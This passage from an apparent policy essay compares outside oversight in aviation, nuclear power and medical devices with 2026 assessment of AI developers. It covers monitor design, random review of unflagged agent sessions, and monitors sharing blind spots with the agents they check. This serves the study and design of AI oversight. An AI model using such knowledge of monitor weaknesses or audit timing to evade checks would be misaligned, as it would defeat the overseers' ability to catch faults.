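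PIP's fraud lasted about nine years, so the company would have had at least one surprise visit under this rule. Five years is still a long time to leave a dangerous device on sale. If surprise visits came exactly five years apart and always exposed the fraud, a fraud that began at a random time would last two and a half years on average. The manufacturer also still chooses and pays the certifier, and the Gujarat experiment tested surprise checks only together with a change to that arrangement.

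### How AI developers' arrangements compare

The 2026 arrangements at AI developers most resemble the voluntary airline programmes, except that they lack a regulator's backing. The table describes outside assessment by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, including embedded evaluators. State audit laws may change some of its entries.

| | Airline programmes | Aircraft certification | US reactors | EU medical devices | AI developers in 2026 |
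|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The airline | The manufacturer selects and pays its representatives, and the FAA oversees them | The NRC chooses its inspectors and charges operators fees; utilities fund INPO | The manufacturer | The developer agrees whom to admit; METR takes no payment for risk assessments |
| Notice | At least a month for LOSA | Representatives work on site | Resident inspectors are there daily; INPO schedules its reviews | Regular audits announced, with a surprise one at least every five years | Agreed in advance |
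| Continuous data | FOQA | No equivalent during design approval | Plant instruments, with indicators reported quarterly | Complaints and incident reports | Developers' monitors, which outsiders see by agreement |
| Protected reporting | ASAP | A ban on interfering with representatives | Legal protection for staff who raise safety concerns | General EU whistleblower law | Some legal protection, but no shared programme like ASAP |
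| Publication | Mostly confidential | Certificates public, much technical evidence private | NRC indicators and most inspection reports public; INPO reports private | Audit reports mostly private | Summaries and some reports, often after the developer's review |
| Power to stop operation | The FAA can ground aircraft | The FAA can refuse approval or ground aircraft | The NRC can order a shutdown | Certifiers can suspend certificates, and authorities can stop sales | Outside assessors have none |

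AI developers have a clear advantage in how much they can record. A LOSA observer has to be in the cockpit, but a developer can store an agent's whole session and give it to an assessor later. OpenAI's random checks of sessions that its first monitors did not flag resemble LOSA, because they extend review beyond alarms to apparently normal activity. LOSA also uses trained people and some outsiders, who would help if the two models miss the same problems.

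A version of ASAP would also be fairly easy to create. Staff at several developers could report monitoring failures to a committee that included an outsider, and they would not be punished for honest mistakes. Investigators could use these reports to decide where to look, though the reports would not replace an investigation.

### Whether the lessons carry over

AI may change too quickly for these forms of oversight to work well. Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967, while AI developers may replace a model within months. A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) every three years would miss several generations of models, and a resident inspector could not spend years getting to know one system. Any measured detection rate might be out of date by publication.

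Rapid change in an AI system is a good reason to measure it more often, but it doesn't weaken the case for independent review, because it also gives the developer more chances to overlook something. The 737 MAX illustrates the danger of treating a change as minor. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing aircraft. AI developers could run new checks after significant changes as well as on set dates, but someone outside the product team would need to decide which changes are significant.

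The lack of an agreed measure of AI misbehaviour is a bigger problem. Engineers can specify how much coolant a reactor may lose, but there is no comparable limit for deception, so a regulator cannot set a meaningful threshold for a green or red score. Copying the NRC's colours would make the underlying judgements look more precise than they are.

Even so, the best-known failures in these industries happened because people used a threshold that was too high or never compared two records, not because numbers were unavailable. Davis-Besse had a precise leak rate, and PIP could have counted every litre of gel. LOSA also trains observers to use common categories and record the context, so that they can assess behaviour that instruments cannot score. AI assessors could do the same and measure how often they agree, but they would need to do this before anyone attached penalties to the scores.

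AI monitors may also share more errors with the systems they check than an aircraft's sensors share with its pilots, because a model monitor and the agent it reads may have very similar training. Aviation solves this problem only partly, since human colleagues can share assumptions too. Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose design they were checking, and Davis-Besse's staff had grown used to seeing boric acid. But an AI developer can make thousands of copies of a monitor, all with the same blind spot, which would repeat an error on a larger scale than any inspection team could.

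The lessons about incentives and access therefore carry over to AI better than the particular instruments do. A company that knows when the auditor will come and what the auditor will examine can prepare for the audit, whether it makes implants or language models. In either kind of company, a manager can also fail to pass on a warning. These industries have no method that AI developers could simply copy for finding faults that nobody has defined. Workers found the hole at Davis-Besse during a repair, when a nozzle moved even though the steel around it should have held it firmly.
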